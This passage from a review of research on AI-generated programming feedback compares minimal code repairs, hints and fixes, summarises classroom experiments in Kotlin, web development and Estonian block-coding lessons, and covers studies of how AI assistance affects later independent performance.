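These studies asked students what they found clear or useful but did not compare how much they learned from small and large corrections. The argument also depends on the small edit being the right one, and repair B is not.

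### Why a small correction might teach less

Students can copy a small patch without understanding it. Birillo and colleagues recorded how 34 computer science students, all new to Kotlin, used the JetBrains hints. The students opened the code hint in 428 sessions and accepted it with one click in 299 of them (70%). In another 309 sessions they stopped after the text hint, which may have been all they needed. The study did not test what the students had learned, so accepting a hint does not prove that a student copied it without thinking. Two of the six students the researchers interviewed avoided the accept button and worked with the code by hand, partly to remember it better.

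Students can struggle to use even a tiny edit. One hint declared a variable with `var complete: Boolean`. The student copied it without the type and then needed three more attempts to give the variable a starting value, twice writing `False` with a capital letter, which Kotlin does not accept.

Students may copy any code they are shown, whatever its size, since they can paste in repair C as easily as repair A. A course can reduce this risk and still use minimal repairs by hiding the repair and showing a hint instead.

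The other objection applies only to small corrections, which by design leave poor structure alone. The loop in `largest` goes through positions, although `for n in nums` would be simpler, and repair A doesn't address this. Feedback prompts often exclude comments on structure or style too. In 2024 tests of open models, Koutcheme and colleagues told the models to ignore style and suggest only changes that make the program work.

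A course can give feedback on structure separately. The assistant in *Closing the Loop* offers planning hints for choosing a strategy, debugging hints, and optimisation hints for performance and readability. But students may not ask for optimisation hints. *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025) found that students in a data science course with the same three kinds of hint rarely requested them, and that only planning hints were linked to better results. A system may therefore have to bring up structure unprompted, perhaps by showing repair C as another solution once the student's own program passes. Strong students may benefit most from this. One teacher in *Partnering with AI* (2025) had no idea how a strong student could extend a task and said the AI was good at suggesting ways to do so.

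### The 2026 study of structured feedback

*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* compared three forms of written feedback in an online introductory web development course. When a student's submission failed, the system showed the usual error messages, either alone or with feedback from GPT-4o. It chose the form at random for each student and exercise. All three prompts included the teacher's sample solution and an instruction to leave code out of the feedback.

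The analysis covers 3,153 student-exercise pairs, from 223 students and 47 exercises, and includes only exercises that the student solved within 30 minutes. The last column is a weighted edit distance between consecutive submissions.

| Feedback | Contents | Pairs | Time to solution | Attempts | Change between submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error messages only | 1,228 | baseline | baseline | 0.074 |
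| General | Up to three issues, each with a fix and a reason | 665 | −11% | −16% | 0.071 |
| Single-issue | One issue, with a fix and a reason | 639 | −19% | −9% | 0.061 |
| Diagnostic | Up to three issues, each with its location and effect but no fix | 621 | −18% | −18% | 0.072 |

Students who received single-issue feedback made the smallest changes between submissions, measured by their own edits rather than the model's corrections. Students can be expected to change less when they hear about one issue at a time, so the result doesn't show that small corrections teach more. The difference is also small compared with the variation between students, and the paper does not test whether it could be due to chance.

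Diagnostic feedback differs from general feedback mainly in leaving out the fixes, yet it saved at least as much time and as many attempts. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so diagnostic feedback may not be better, but telling students how to fix each issue brought no visible benefit. On the part of the course about technologies newer than GPT-4o's training data, diagnostic feedback cut the time by 19%, while the savings from general (5%) and single-issue feedback (9%) were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o could still spot errors in new material but proposed outdated fixes.

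Of the 31 messages that students rated poor, 12 recommended an older version of the technology. Another 12 criticized code that did the same as the examples in the course materials, so a student who followed this advice would have changed working code.

The study can't show whether feedback helped students who would otherwise have failed, because 98.1% to 99.2% of the pairs in every group ended in a solution. It also did not test the students later without help.

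### Classroom experiments on hints and fixes

No published classroom experiment appears to have varied the size of a correction while keeping everything else the same. The closest experiments vary the form of the help.

*The Right Kind of Help* (Ghosh, Malva and colleagues, 2025) compared showing pupils a fix with asking them a question based on the same fix. The researchers randomly divided 398 pupils aged 9 to 15, from 22 Estonian schools, into four groups. The pupils solved maze puzzles by assembling blocks of code. In the first lesson, one group had no help. A second could ask for a suggested edit that moved their program closer to the solution, and apply it by pressing a button. A third saw the suggested edit with one block missing and had to choose the right block from three options. The fourth answered questions about planning a solution. At least a week later, all the pupils solved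 15 puzzles without help. Three of these puzzles combined ideas in new ways.

| Help in the first lesson | Solved in the first lesson | Solved later without help | Solved later, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 61.1% | 26.1% |
| Suggested edit | 97.2% | 63.3% | 30.8% |
| Quiz on the suggested edit | 86.5% | 62.3% | 35.7% |
| Planning quiz | 86.2% | 62.8% | 36.0% |

Suggested edits raised success during practice by 24 percentage points, but the four groups did about equally well a week later. The pupils who saw edits spent about five seconds per puzzle on the feedback, compared with 13 and 16 seconds for the two quizzes, so many probably applied the edit without much thought, though this did them no measurable harm. The quizzes may have helped with the new combinations, but that comparison used only three puzzles and none of the differences was statistically significant.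 All the suggested edits came from the same method, so the experiment provides no evidence about larger ones.

Heickal and Lan's classroom study of 215 students also tested a lower level of the ladder, where students see a new test case that their program should fail. Unlike their hints, the test cases were not linked to more students eventually solving the problem, and even valid ones did not reduce the number of further submissions. Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners lack the debugging skills to learn much from such a test case. This weakens the assumption behind the ladder that students learn most from the least help, at least for students who can't yet use that help.

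After a failed submission, the student's next one passed more tests 31% of the time without AI feedback, 33% with a test case and 35% with a hint. These differences were small and could be due to chance.

Experiments outside programming had larger samples and tested people after removing the help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials that randomly gave some adults access to GPT-5 while they practised fractions, then took it away without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled trial, with 585 participants, people who had used the model solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for those who had practised without it.

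Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the group without the model. The groups had done about equally well before practice, but people chose how to use the model, so the form of help may not have caused the difference.

Results from skilled work are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, people given access to an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could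 no longer use it. In a mathematical proof course described in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 students with early access to AI support got higher homework marks than 78 students without it, but the two groups did about equally well on an exam without AI (70.0 and 71.5).

Students' opinions of feedback are a poor guide to whether it helps them. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested rewritten Python error messages on 103 people, who found them more readable than the standard ones but did not fix significantly more errors or fix them faster.

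Choi and colleagues ran two randomised trials in an online data science course, in which some students had to answer a reflection question when they asked for a hint. Students who reflected before seeing the hint wrote more thoughtful answers than those who reflected afterwards, but they were less satisfied with the hints. Their immediate performance was no different, though students could resubmit until the deadline and almost all got full marks on most assignments.
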